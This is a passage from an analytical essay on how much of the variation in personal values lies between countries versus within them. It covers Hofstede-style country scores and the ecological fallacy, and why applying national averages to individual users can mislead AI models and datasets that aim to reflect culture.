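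IBM's employees were not representative of the general public, so *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) is a better guide to it. The study used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. A later summary puts the average between-country share in their study at a little over 10 per cent, which is more than double Hofstede's figure but still leaves an overlap of about 73 per cent.

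People nearly everywhere agreed that values to do with autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to other people) were important. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if the members of each culture share a distinct outlook. In Schwartz's questionnaire, honouring one's parents counts towards conformity, while caring for the people close to you counts towards benevolence. If the pattern carries over to the woman's dilemma, Chinese and American people may differ somewhat over whether she should do what her father expects, and much less over how much he ought to matter to her. A dataset that trains a model to assume that Chinese people care more about their families would then misrepresent how the two groups differ.

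### Estimates from sample averages

Steel and Taras (2010), in *Culture as a consequence*, pooled 508 smaller studies that used Hofstede's questionnaire or something close to it, with 2,115 samples and about 500,000 people from 66 countries. They treated each sample's average as one data point and used a multilevel model to separate variation among samples in the same country from variation between countries. Differences between countries accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in sample averages for uncertainty avoidance, 12 per cent for power distance, 8 per cent for masculinity and 3 per cent for individualism. The low share for individualism weakens the case for datasets built on a contrast between individualist and collectivist countries.

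Taras, Steel and Kirkman, two of whom wrote the study, cite it as finding that 10 to 30 per cent of the variance lies between countries, so readers who rely on their citation may get a different impression of the results. The study is also slightly inconsistent, because its discussion section says that 82 to 92 per cent of the variance lies within countries, but a between-country share of 3 per cent would leave 97 per cent within them.

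For their own study, Taras and colleagues enlarged the pool to 558 publications, including 419 journal articles; most of the rest were doctoral dissertations. Respondents averaged 29 years of age and 14 years of education. Some countries had too few samples to analyse separately, so the researchers merged them into regions, such as the Arab countries and Scandinavia, which left 32 countries and regions. They put all the scores on one scale, standardised them separately for each type of questionnaire and gave larger samples more weight. On each of Hofstede's four original dimensions, 16 to 21 per cent of the variation was between countries.

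That is at least five times the earlier figure for individualism, although both come from a similar pool of studies. The later paper does not explain the jump. The earlier one treated each country in each decade as a separate unit and used a different statistical model, but it is unclear whether this accounts for the whole difference. Because the estimates are so sensitive to method, their full range is a safer guide than any one of them.

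| Data | What counts as one data point | Between-country share (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's IBM surveys | a person | 4.2 | 83 |
| IBM surveys, reanalysis | a person's answer to one question | 1–7 | 78–92 |
| Three datasets on Schwartz's values | a person | a little over 10 | about 73 |
| 508 pooled studies | a sample's average | 3–18 | 64–86 |
| 558 pooled studies | a sample's average | 16–21 | 61–66 |

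The overlaps are for two countries, one a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below it. The overlaps in the last two rows are for samples, so the overlap between people would be larger.

Whether such shares count as small depends on the purpose. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, applies the statistician Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, which treat 1 per cent of variance as a small effect, 9 per cent as medium and 25 per cent as large. By that standard, the largest estimates in the table are closer to large than to medium. Gerhart also points out that 6 per cent of variance equals a correlation of 0.24, about as good as some tests employers use to select staff. An employer with thousands of applicants can gain from such a test, even though it will misjudge many of them. A developer who sets a default for millions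 of users is in a similar position, unlike someone advising one woman about her father.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest figures come from studies that compare sample averages, which hide most of the disagreement among people. In an invented example, the variance is 1 between countries, 4 between samples from the same country and 15 between people in the same sample. Countries then account for 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of the variance among sample averages, but only 1/(1 + 4 + 15), or 5 per cent, of the variance among individuals. Hofstede's 4.2 per cent and the 16 to 21 per cent of Taras and colleagues could therefore reflect much the same pattern of variation.

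Nobody can convert a between-country share of variance among samples into a share among people without the original answers. Steel and Taras's samples averaged 355 people, and replacing 355 answers with one mean removes nearly all the disagreement within a sample, which raises the share. But the pooled samples also come from different occupations, years and questionnaires, which adds variation within countries and lowers the share. Steel and Taras defend letting samples stand in for individuals, arguing that the way researchers happen to group people mostly adds random error. They may be right about relationships, such as whether older people are less individualist, but the argument doesn't work for shares of variance.

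Measurement error makes the share among individuals look too small. People misread questions, or tick 4 today and 3 next week. The slips largely cancel out in a country mean, but they stay in the spread around it. If $r$ is the reliability of a question, meaning the fraction of the variation in answers that is not such noise, then

$$\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{r}$$

A single survey question might have a reliability of 0.5. Correcting for this would raise Hofstede's 4.2 per cent to 8.4 and reduce the overlap from 83 to 76 per cent. That strengthens the case for cultural contrasts, but the share is still small. Taras and colleagues could not make this correction because most of the studies they pooled did not report reliability.

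Differences in how people understand a question or use a rating scale work in the opposite direction. They can make country means differ even when people's values are the same, and so raise the between-country share. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether response styles or the tendency to judge oneself against one's compatriots explained their results, and ruled out both.

The choice of respondents can raise or lower the share of variation in values that lies between countries. Matched samples, such as Hofstede's IBM employees or Schwartz's teachers, make respondents from the same country more alike, which raises the share. But matching can also remove real differences between countries, which lowers it. Steel and Taras cite Schwartz's point that a well-paid, highly educated IBM employee is probably less typical of the population in Pakistan or El Salvador than in Switzerland. Such employees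 may differ less between countries than the general populations do.

Gerhart expects larger country differences when a questionnaire asks people to describe their society, as GLOBE's did, rather than themselves, because they may then report what they think is typical or even stereotypical. People can agree that their compatriots are devoted to their families while differing widely in their own devotion. In GLOBE's data on companies, country explained 23 per cent of the variation in how managers described their organisations' practices, though averaging the answers within each company also raised this figure. Of the nine dimensions, the two for collectivism had the lowest shares, at 10 and 9 per cent.

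Gerhart then calculated that national culture, as GLOBE measures it, accounted for about a quarter of the 23 per cent, or 6 per cent of the total variation. The rest could come from anything else that differs between countries, such as laws or wealth, so the share for country is an upper limit on the share for culture.

Countries can differ greatly in behaviour without differing in values. Nearly everyone in Germany drives on the right and nearly everyone in Britain drives on the left, so close to 100 per cent of the variation in which side people drive on is between the countries. McSweeney uses driving and Saudi Arabia's ban on public drinking to show that laws and coercion can make people act alike without shared values. How near adult children live to their parents also depends on factors such as rents, pensions and the supply of care homes. A dataset that accurately records a large difference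 in where people live could still mislead a model by presenting it as a difference in how much they care about their parents.

### A similar number that measures something else

Field, Bosco and colleagues (2021) report in *More alike than different?* that models of culture explain about 5 to 7 per cent of the variance in research findings. They measured how much the relationship between two things, such as job satisfaction and the intention to quit, varies with the country of the study. Their figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the variation in people's values lies between countries.

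One study took 136 pairs of variables from metaBUS, a database of more than a million published correlations from applied psychology. For each pair, it tested how well six ways of classifying countries, including Hofstede's dimensions, Schwartz's and two sets from GLOBE, explained the variation in the correlations. Hofstede's dimensions explained the least, at 4.6 per cent, and a United Nations list that sorts countries by geography explained the most, at 6.8 per cent, although the margins of error overlap too much for a firm ranking.

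The average difference in correlation attributed to culture is about 0.06. For example, the correlation between bad moods and wanting to quit would be 0.31 in Confucian countries and 0.25 in English-speaking ones. A study would need 8,728 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. More than three fifths of the findings came from North America, so we can conclude less about most other regions.

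Two countries can have identical correlations and very different averages, or the reverse, so these results can't be added to the table above. But they are useful for writing advice. The link between being dissatisfied with a job and wanting to leave it hardly varied with culture. A warning to the woman that she may come to resent a job she took out of duty relies on a relationship of this kind, and such relationships seem to vary less across cultures than the contrast between individualists and collectivists would suggest.

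### Would another grouping do better?

It is reasonable to expect countries to have distinct values, since schools, laws and media are mostly national and, until recently, people met few foreigners. But many borders cut across older communities. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. They argue that country works as a stand-in for culture only if people differ little within countries and a lot between them, and they tested whether other groupings meet these conditions better.

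The researchers sorted the same samples by occupation, social class, education, generation, age and gender. Occupation explained the most variation. Its seven categories, from workers to top managers and students, explained about half the variation in power distance. They also explained more of the variation in individualism than country did. Social class gave similar results, as expected, since the researchers had coded it largely from occupation. Age and gender explained almost nothing.

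Country explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in masculinity, and occupation explained 12.8 per cent. Taras and colleagues still call occupation the more meaningful grouping because its F statistic was higher, at 18.3 against 6.2. They are right that 32 countries will always capture more variation than seven occupations, if only by luck. But an F statistic mostly reflects how certain it is that groups differ, and Gerhart warns against reading it as a measure of how much they differ. The published figures suggest a pool of roughly 800 samples, in which luck alone would give the countries about 4 per cent of the variation and the occupations about 1 per cent. Country still explains more of the variation in masculinity after subtracting these amounts.

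Taras and colleagues also grouped the samples by conditions in the country at the time of the survey, such as national income, economic freedom, corruption and unemployment. Several of these explained much more of the variation in values than country did. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment each explained close to half the variation in power distance. But these conditions are themselves characteristics of countries, so grouping by economic freedom puts everyone surveyed in Sweden in a given year in the same group, just as grouping by country does. Economic freedom can explain more than country only because countries change over the decades, because the researchers had merged some countries into regions, or because the two analyses used different samples. The results are good evidence that a country's values change over time, but weaker evidence that which country people live in matters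 little to their values.

The last step was latent class analysis, which sorts samples into groups that are as similar as possible internally and as different as possible from each other. It produced four groups for individualism and seven or eight for each of the other three dimensions. Membership in the individualism groups depended largely on personal class and national income. The poorest people were the most collectivist and the richest the most individualist, with two groups in between. Country itself helped to predict membership only for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, and then only weakly. This suggests that much of the apparent East–West difference in individualism is a difference in wealth, which would make sense because people with money depend less on relatives. It also means that a score from the 1970s is a poor description of China today.

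The pooled data cannot prove that wealth changes values. Steel and Taras argue that it probably does, because a person's class and education can change within a few years, faster than most researchers expect values to change. But values may also influence who stays in education and who gets promoted. Steel and Taras also found that the link between personal background and values varies by country. More educated samples were less accepting of inequalities in power in countries with more political and economic freedom, but more accepting of them in less free countries. A developer who replaced nationality with education would miss this difference.

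Both pooled studies suggest that a young lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a farmer in Kansas or a builder working a few blocks away. This is a reasonable guess from their results, but neither study made any comparisons involving lawyers. Even among sample averages, no grouping explained more than about half the variation on any dimension. An engineer's profession may be as useful to a model as her nationality for predicting her values, but a dataset of what engineers believe would still be wrong about many of them.

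### Many small differences add up

A defender of cultural contrasts can accept all these figures and still argue that cultures differ in their combinations of values. Chinese and American people may overlap heavily on family duty, on religion and on trust in strangers, yet differ clearly when all three are considered together.

The mathematics supports this. If two countries differ by $d$ on each of $n$ questions, and answers to different questions are unrelated among compatriots, the distance between the countries on all the questions together is

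$$D = d\sqrt{n}$$

and a person who knows someone's answers can tell which of the two countries they come from with a probability of $\Phi(D/2)$. With $d$ at 0.46, which corresponds to a share of 5 per cent, one answer gives the right country 59 per cent of the time. Ten answers give it 77 per cent of the time, and forty answers 93 per cent. On the combined score the two countries overlap by only 15 per cent.

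Real answers are not unrelated. Someone who goes to church every week is more likely to oppose abortion, so the second answer adds less than the first. If answers within each country correlate at $r$, and the gaps between the countries all run in the same direction as those correlations, then

$$D = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

If the answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.1, accuracy on forty questions drops from 93 to 74 per cent, and no number of extra questions of the same kind would raise it above 77. But questionnaires such as the World Values Survey cover many topics, and countries differ on some of them by much more than 0.46 standard deviations, so high accuracy is realistic. The alignment dataset PLURAL reports 89.4 per cent accuracy in telling five countries apart, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

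Most human variation in any single gene lies within populations, but a person's ancestry can be inferred from many genes together. In 2020, Muthukrishna and colleagues measured cultural distance by applying a tool from genetics, the fixation index ($F_{ST}$), to the World Values Survey. They treated questions rather like genes and answers like gene variants. For a pair of countries, the index is the share of variation in answers that lies between the countries rather than within them, averaged over many questions. They published the distances of other countries from the United States and from China.

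For two countries of equal weight and a question answered on a scale, the index is

$$F_{ST} = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

so a $d$ of 0.46 gives 0.05 again. It stays at 0.05 whether there are one or forty questions of this kind, while the accuracy of guessing a person's country climbs from 59 to 93 per cent. A researcher could truthfully report both that two countries are only 0.05 apart and that a program can nearly always tell their people apart. Yao and colleagues overlooked this when they judged the size of cultural differences by their classifier's accuracy. Even with real people's answers instead of synthetic ones, high accuracy could come from a great many small differences.

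### From the country back to a value

Recognising a person's country from forty answers is useful for studying populations. A model advising the woman has to do the reverse and guess a particular value from her country, so it can't combine small differences across many answers.

Suppose the model guesses, for each of forty questions, that a person's answer lies on their own country's side of the midpoint between the two countries. If 5 per cent of the variance is between countries, the model is right 59 per cent of the time, or on about 24 of the 40 questions, compared with 20 by chance. Forty answers can be combined to infer a person's country, because each gives some evidence about the same fact. But knowing the country gives only weak evidence about each answer, and that evidence is no stronger for the fortieth question than for the first.

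Knowing someone's country improves a guess at their exact answer on a scale even less. Guessing the country mean instead of the world mean multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which reduces it by 2.5 per cent if the between-country share $\rho$ is 0.05 and by 11 per cent if it is 0.20. The person's own answers to related questions would probably help far more, and Abels and colleagues' work with personas suggests the same for national averages.

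Guessing many of a person's values from their country also produces a combination that few people hold. If someone has a 0.59 chance of falling on their country's side of each of forty unrelated questions, the chance that they do so on all forty is 0.59^40, or less than one in a billion. About one such person would be expected in a country of 1.4 billion. Correlations between answers make such people less rare than this, but still far from typical. Li and colleagues trained each of their models on a culture's average answers to 50 questions, so each model may have learned a set of values that almost no one in that culture holds.

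## Can a country's average be applied to its citizens?

A set of average answers can describe a country accurately and still match almost nobody who lives there. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a fact that holds only of group averages. The name comes from sociologists' use of "ecological" for early studies of groups, which were usually the populations of areas such as counties. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a passage in which Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer credit Selvin with naming the fallacy in 1958 but trace the idea back at least to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

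Giving a model a country's scores may lead it to make any of three inferences. Suppose China scores low on individualism. The model may infer that the woman whose father is ill isn't very individualist. If countries where people value obedience are also more religious, it may infer that an obedient person is probably religious. Or it may infer only that Chinese people, on average, would advise the woman to stay near her father. These inferences fail for different reasons, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

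Inferring one citizen's values from a country's average is risky mainly because people in the same country differ so much. An average can also mislead about the majority. If 60 people in 100 answer 2 on a five-point scale and the other 40 answer 5, the mean is 3.2, which is above the midpoint of 3 even though most people answered below it. Inferring correlations among people from correlations among countries can produce a worse mistake, because even the direction may be wrong.

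### Robinson's literacy figures

The classic example is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among places. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of those born in the United States. But states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy. Someone who had only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was better educated.

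| Correlation with illiteracy | Among individuals | Across 48 states | Across nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

For race, the correlation had the same direction at both levels, but it was more than four times as large across the nine divisions as among individuals.

Robinson attributes the mismatch to the fact that the percentages don't show how many people belong to both groups. New England had about 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents, and about 4,000 people were both. That last number could have been anything from 0 to 76,000 without changing either percentage or the correlation across divisions. Survey averages also leave out this overlap. If 60 per cent of a country's people say their parents' wishes matter greatly, and 60 per cent say their careers do, anywhere from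 20 to 60 per cent may say both. A developer can't tell from the two figures whether people who value their parents' wishes care less about their careers.

The correlations also grew when Robinson merged states into larger divisions. Merging countries into an East and a West is the extreme case, because it leaves only two points on a graph, and a straight line always runs through two points. Any two values on which East and West differ will therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 across the two groups, however those values are related among individuals.

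Robinson concluded that researchers can't use correlations among areas as substitutes for correlations among individuals. He thought they did so only because they lacked data on individuals. His argument doesn't rule out using area correlations to study the areas themselves, and Hofstede's defenders see research on national culture as that kind of study.

### How the two levels combine

Robinson also gave an exact relation between the levels. Rearranged and applied to countries, it is

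$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\,r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two values, $x$ and $y$, among individuals in all countries combined. The term $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between country means, weighted by population, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the average correlation within countries. The terms $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are the shares of the variance in $x$ and $y$ that lie between countries.

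To use invented numbers, let $x$ be the importance a person gives to obedience and $y$ the importance of religion. Suppose 10 per cent of the variation in each lies between countries, the correlation across countries is 0.7, and the correlation within countries is −0.1. Then

$$r = 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.02$$

Countries that value obedience are much more religious, but among the world's people the two are practically unrelated. Within each country, people who value obedience are even slightly less religious than others. So little of the variation in these values lies between countries that a perfect correlation across countries would add only 0.1 to the correlation among individuals worldwide. That correlation therefore depends almost entirely on how the values are related within countries.

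Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, which Hofstede called the reverse ecological fallacy. Psychologists often build a scale from questions that correlate among individuals, then average it by country. Suppose two questions correlate at 0.5 within countries but at −0.5 across them. With the same shares as before, the overall correlation is 0.40, and a psychologist could reasonably add the two answers into one score. But countries that are high on one question tend to be low on the other. When the psychologist averages the score by country, these differences partly cancel, and two very different countries can end up with similar scores.

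*Opposite Ends of the Same Stick* (Taras, Sarala and colleagues, 2013) provides a possible example. The researchers took a questionnaire that the psychologist Singelis designed for individuals, which scores individualism and collectivism separately, and averaged the scores by country. The averages correlated with Hofstede's individualism scores at 0.42 for individualism and −0.61 for collectivism. Both correlations are in the expected direction, but ranking countries by Singelis's individualism scale would give a noticeably different order from Hofstede's. The change from individuals to countries may not fully explain the difference, because few countries had data and the two measures came from different respondents.

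### Where Hofstede's dimensions come from

Hofstede's dimensions describe countries by construction. He averaged the answers to each question by country and then looked for questions whose country means rose and fell together. The current questionnaire keeps this form. In the scoring rules that Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, set out, a country's individualism is, apart from a constant,

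$$35\,(m_{\text{security}} - m_{\text{home}}) + 35\,(m_{\text{respect}} - m_{\text{interest}})$$

Each $m$ is a country's mean rating of how important something is in an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance). People rate job security, time for their personal or home life, a job that family and friends respect, and interesting work. A country scores higher if its people care more about time at home and interesting work than about security and respect.

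Applying this formula to one person's answers would produce a score that means little. The score could fall anywhere from −280 to 280, while the published country scores run from 0 to 100. And if the woman wanted time at home to look after her father and answered that it mattered most to her, the formula would score her as more individualist.

Hofstede repeatedly stressed that his framework applies only to nations, as Taras, Sarala and colleagues note. In *Culture's Consequences* he warned that cultures are not "king-size individuals". Many readers applied the dimensions to individuals anyway. In 2002 the psychologist Michael Bond objected that psychologists had spent two decades treating a contrast among nations as if it described the psychology of their citizens. He made the objection in "Reclaiming the individual from Hofstede's ecological analysis", a comment on the meta-analysis by Oyserman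 and colleagues.

Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, complain that researchers and teachers still apply national scores to individuals. They argue that the dimensions of Hofstede and GLOBE "do not exist at the individual level", and that practitioners should not use the scores in decisions about individuals. Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, extend the warning to organisations. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* gives the statistical reason, which is that questions that correlate across nations do not correlate in the same way among individuals. It examines five articles from leading journals, in fields from marketing to accounting, and finds the fallacy in all five. McSweeney adds that some users treat national culture as determining what people do, which leaves no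 room for other influences or for choice.

Individuals differ in how much they value independence or accept hierarchy, and researchers can measure this by asking them. Brewer and Venaik are right about the scores, but their wording could suggest that individuals have no such values. Taras, Kirkman and Steel (2010), in *Examining the Impact of Culture's Consequences*, pooled 598 studies of more than 200,000 people. When measured in individuals, these kinds of values had an average correlation of 0.18 with outcomes such as job performance and commitment to an employer.

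A person's own values therefore predict a little about how they feel and act, and their country should predict less. If 5 per cent of the variation in a value lies between countries, a person's score on that value correlates with their country's mean at √0.05, or about 0.22. If nationality affected an outcome only through that value, the country's mean would correlate with the outcome at 0.22 × 0.18 (the value's own correlation with the outcome), or about 0.04.

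### Are individualism and collectivism opposites?

Hofstede put individualism and collectivism at two ends of one scale, so a more collectivist country is less individualist by definition. Whether this also holds for individual people matters to a developer who writes preference pairs. For Chinese users, the developer might mark the dutiful answer as preferred and the independent answer as rejected, which makes sense if caring more about one's family means caring less about one's independence.

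Taras, Sarala and colleagues tested whether individualism and collectivism are opposites, using six questionnaires that measure them separately. They had the original answers of 24,514 people and results from 149 publications. In the original answers, the two scores were nearly unrelated on four of the questionnaires. On one, people who scored high on individualism tended to score low on collectivism, and on another they tended to score high on both.

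When the researchers compared the averages of whole samples, the scores were strongly negatively correlated on two of the questionnaires where they had been nearly unrelated among individuals. Taras, Sarala and colleagues suggest that this is why Hofstede and GLOBE, who compared nations, settled on a single scale.

The structure tends to change between levels, but not always. Singelis's questionnaire gave correlations near zero at every level, including −0.13 across countries. Some of the other questionnaires had only a few sample averages available. The wording of the questions can also affect the correlations. In two questionnaires, more than four fifths of the items came in opposed pairs, which encourages people to answer as if they had to choose. People who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both scales, which can hide a negative correlation.

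Still, the data on individuals give a developer little reason to assume that devotion to family makes people less independent. Psychologists make the same assumption. Of the 126 hypotheses in the publications, 87 per cent came in pairs that predicted one result for individualism and the opposite for collectivism, although the studies measured the two separately.

The woman may want the job badly and also feel strongly that she belongs with her father, which would explain why she can't decide. A model that learned to treat one wish as evidence against the other would misread her.

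### National culture as a property of groups

A defender of national culture can accept all of this and reply that nations are worth studying in their own right. *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) tested whether the regions of a country resemble each other more than they resemble regions elsewhere. According to *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (Van Pinxteren, 2019), Minkov and Hofstede averaged the answers to 26 value questions from the World Values Survey in each of 299 regions across 28 countries, then used a clustering program to group regions with similar averages. Sub-Saharan Africa was a hard case because so many of its borders are colonial, but 58 of the 64 regions there still grouped with others from their own country.

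Van Pinxteren accepts the reasoning but doubts that regions are the right unit. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the national average, however much the groups differ. He sorted people by ethnic group or home language, using 2014 and 2015 data from the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. Of 187 such groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67 per cent) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91 per cent for regions. All twelve Liberian groups clustered together, while Zambia's four groups were in four different clusters.

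The Afrobarometer asks mostly about democracy and governance, so some groups may have clustered because they live under the same government and answered questions about it. Even so, both studies support using a country's mean as a rough summary of many of the groups within it. They don't support applying that mean to an individual, because they compare only averages.

*Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept* finds that the averages of 60 Russian regions, based on 18,768 respondents, form an individualism–collectivism dimension much like the one that separates countries. Wealth is again one of its antecedents. This strengthens the case that the dimension describes real differences among groups, and it means that the dimension can describe groups other than countries.

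The most ambitious defence comes from Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*. Bond is a co-author, which is consistent with his earlier objection to applying Hofstede's contrasts to individuals. Akaliyski and colleagues argue that culture is collective by definition, so measuring it by differences among individuals contradicts the concept. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards a central tendency. In World Values Survey data, they find that individuals' values form concentric circles around their nation's centre. Once they average the answers by town or region, nations account for most of the variation. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic categories add very little to what nations already explain.

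This last finding is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to replace nationality with another label. It also seems hard to reconcile with Zambia's four clusters and with the pooled studies in which occupation explained more of the variation in individualism than country did. But the three results need not contradict each other, because the pooled studies compared sample averages from many different questionnaires, and van Pinxteren's data cover only Africa.

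Akaliyski and colleagues call the effect of averaging the "miracle of aggregation" because it removes random noise and arbitrary variation. As in the pooled studies, averaging also raises the share of variation that lies between countries, without making people any more alike. If countries account for 5 per cent of the variation among people, and regions of the same country differ only by chance, then countries account for 5/(5 + 95/100), or 84 per cent, of the variation among regional averages based on 100 people each.

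Averaging is the right method for finding a country's central tendency, but it treats individual differences as noise and removes them. These include what this particular woman thinks she owes her father, which a model needs to know to advise her well. The gravitational field analogy supports the guess that she is slightly closer to the Chinese average than a randomly chosen American would be, which was already consistent with the large overlap between countries.

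Fischer and Poortinga (2012), in *Are cultural values the same as the values of individuals*, defend a different step, arguing that values have a similar structure in individuals and in countries. If they are right, $r_{\text{between}}$ and $r_{\text{within}}$ usually have the same sign and a similar size. For example, if two values correlate at 0.5 across countries and 0.4 within them, and 10 per cent of the variation in each value lies between countries, the overall correlation is 0.41. A researcher could then study countries to learn roughly which values go together in people. This would support the inference from obedience to religion, provided that those two values fit the general pattern. It would not support the inference from a country's average to a person, because the two levels can have an identical structure even when only 5 per cent of the variation lies between countries.

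Researchers haven't settled how far the similarity goes. Dülmer, a sociologist, describes the distinction between individual and cultural values as a matter of debate and cites Fischer and Poortinga's article. Schwartz developed a separate theory for each level. In *Values: Cultural and individual*, he treats individual values as an aspect of personality and cultural orientations as ideas that justify how a society's institutions work, but he also asks whether two theories are necessary. The argument for similarity is harder to extend to Hofstede's and GLOBE's dimensions because answers to their questions correlate differently among individuals than among countries.

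### From a dimension to a new question

A developer who makes predictions only about countries avoids the ecological fallacy. For example, the developer might want to predict how Chinese people would answer, on average, a question that no survey has asked them. A dimension score can help if a country's average answers to some related questions predict its average answers to the others.

Gerlach and Eriksson tested this for three of Hofstede's dimensions, with 22,863 people in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to the questions in a scale are related, for which researchers usually want at least 0.70. Across countries, alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. A negative value means that countries scoring high on some of the questions tended to score low on others. The resulting country scores correlated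 with the published ones at 0.23 for individualism, 0.28 for indulgence and 0.17 for power distance.

The original scales had much higher alphas in 1980, at 0.77 for individualism and 0.84 for power distance. When an earlier revision of the questionnaire produced poor results, Hofstede suggested that poorly matched samples were partly to blame. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore repeated their analysis with only female students aged 18 to 28, but the alphas were still 0.13, 0.37 and −0.34.

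Nearly four fifths of their respondents were students, so a representative sample might give better results. Values may also have changed. Their individualism scores agreed better, at 0.41, with country scores pooled from studies of the 2000s than with Hofstede's published ones. But even Minkov (2017), who wrote the current questionnaire's manual with Hofstede, says in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody has ever fully replicated it.

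A country's published individualism score may therefore be a poor predictor of how its people answer even the four job questions meant to measure individualism. Predicting their views on ailing parents from the same score requires a larger inference, and a developer should check such predictions against survey answers on that subject before relying on them.

### Giving a model a country's scores

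Suppose a woman asks a model for advice about caring for a sick parent, and the developer has added to the prompt that she comes from a country scoring 20 out of 100 on individualism. To use the score, the model has to infer what people in her country think about this on average, and then what she thinks.

To find how well a country's score predicts a person's answer, multiply the score's correlation with country averages by the correlation between those averages and individuals' answers. Suppose the score correlates with countries' average answers on caring for parents at 0.41, the best figure that Gerlach and Eriksson found for a whole scale. If 5 per cent of the variation in answers lies between countries, the score correlates with individuals' answers at 0.41 × 0.22, or 0.09. Using the score would then reduce the typical error in guessing a person's answer by 0.4 per cent. If the between-country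 share were 20 per cent, the reduction would be 1.7 per cent. The country's actual mean answer to the question would do better, with reductions of 2.5 and 11 per cent, so a developer who has that mean has no reason to use the dimension score instead. Yet a score of 20 out of 100 looks decisive because it doesn't show how much people in the same country differ.

Some requests are about countries. If a company asks a model where an advertisement that celebrates independence is likely to be well received, it wants to know about average reactions, so country-level scores are appropriate. The model still needs evidence that individualism scores predict reactions to advertisements. Sukiennik and colleagues also asked for a country mean when they told models to answer as an average person from a country. The same prompt would be a poor way to prepare a model to advise someone from that country.

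A dataset with one answer per country for each question, like Li and colleagues' averages for 50 questions, does not show which values go together among people in the same country. Its only correlations are across countries or cultures, and Li and colleagues had only nine cultures. A single model trained on many countries' averages could learn a correlation of 0.7 between obedience and religion, when the correlation among people is −0.02. If the woman mentioned that she prays for her father, the model might infer that she wants to obey him, although religious people in her country are slightly less inclined than others to value obedience. Keeping each survey respondent's answers together, as Abels and colleagues did in their personas, preserves the correlations between values within a country. A model could then use what she says about one value to better guess another.

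## Which contrasts between countries hold up?

Country averages are useful for describing countries if the differences between them are real. The most studied contrast is between individualist Westerners and collectivist Asians. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) uses the English-language studies from 1980 to 1999 to test whether Americans are more individualist and less collectivist than other people.

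Oyserman and colleagues pooled 83 studies. Fifty compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries, and 35 compared European Americans (the paper's term for white Americans) with other Americans, with two studies doing both. The researchers expressed each gap between groups in standard deviations and called gaps below 0.4 small and those above 0.7 large. The answers of two groups overlap by 90 per cent when the gap is 0.25 and by 74 per cent when it is 0.66.

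| Compared with | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| Nigeria | – | −0.96 |
| Mexico | – | −0.55 |
| Puerto Rico | −0.31 | – |
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| African Americans | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Latino Americans | −0.01 | −0.21 |
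| Asian Americans | 0.24 | −0.39 |

Positive numbers mean Americans scored higher, or European Americans in the last three rows. A dash means there were too few studies to pool.

If the usual contrast were right, the first column would be positive and the second negative. The three Chinese populations and India fit. Japan doesn't, because the Japanese were slightly less individualist than Americans but no more collectivist. Koreans were also less individualist, with no reliable difference in collectivism. According to the paper's abstract, Chinese people showed large effects on both individualism and collectivism, but by the paper's own thresholds only Taiwan's effects were large, and mainland China's were moderate.

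The American results give little support for treating minorities as collectivists. African Americans were more individualist than European Americans and about equally collectivist. Latino Americans were as individualist as European Americans and slightly more collectivist. Only Asian Americans were both less individualist and more collectivist than European Americans, as expected, and those differences were small.

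The 1.2 per cent share that McSweeney cites from this meta-analysis corresponds to a gap of 0.22 between two countries, close to the result for Japan. But the gap for mainland China corresponds to 5 per cent and the gap for Taiwan to 13 per cent, so 1.2 per cent is a poor guide to any particular pair of countries.

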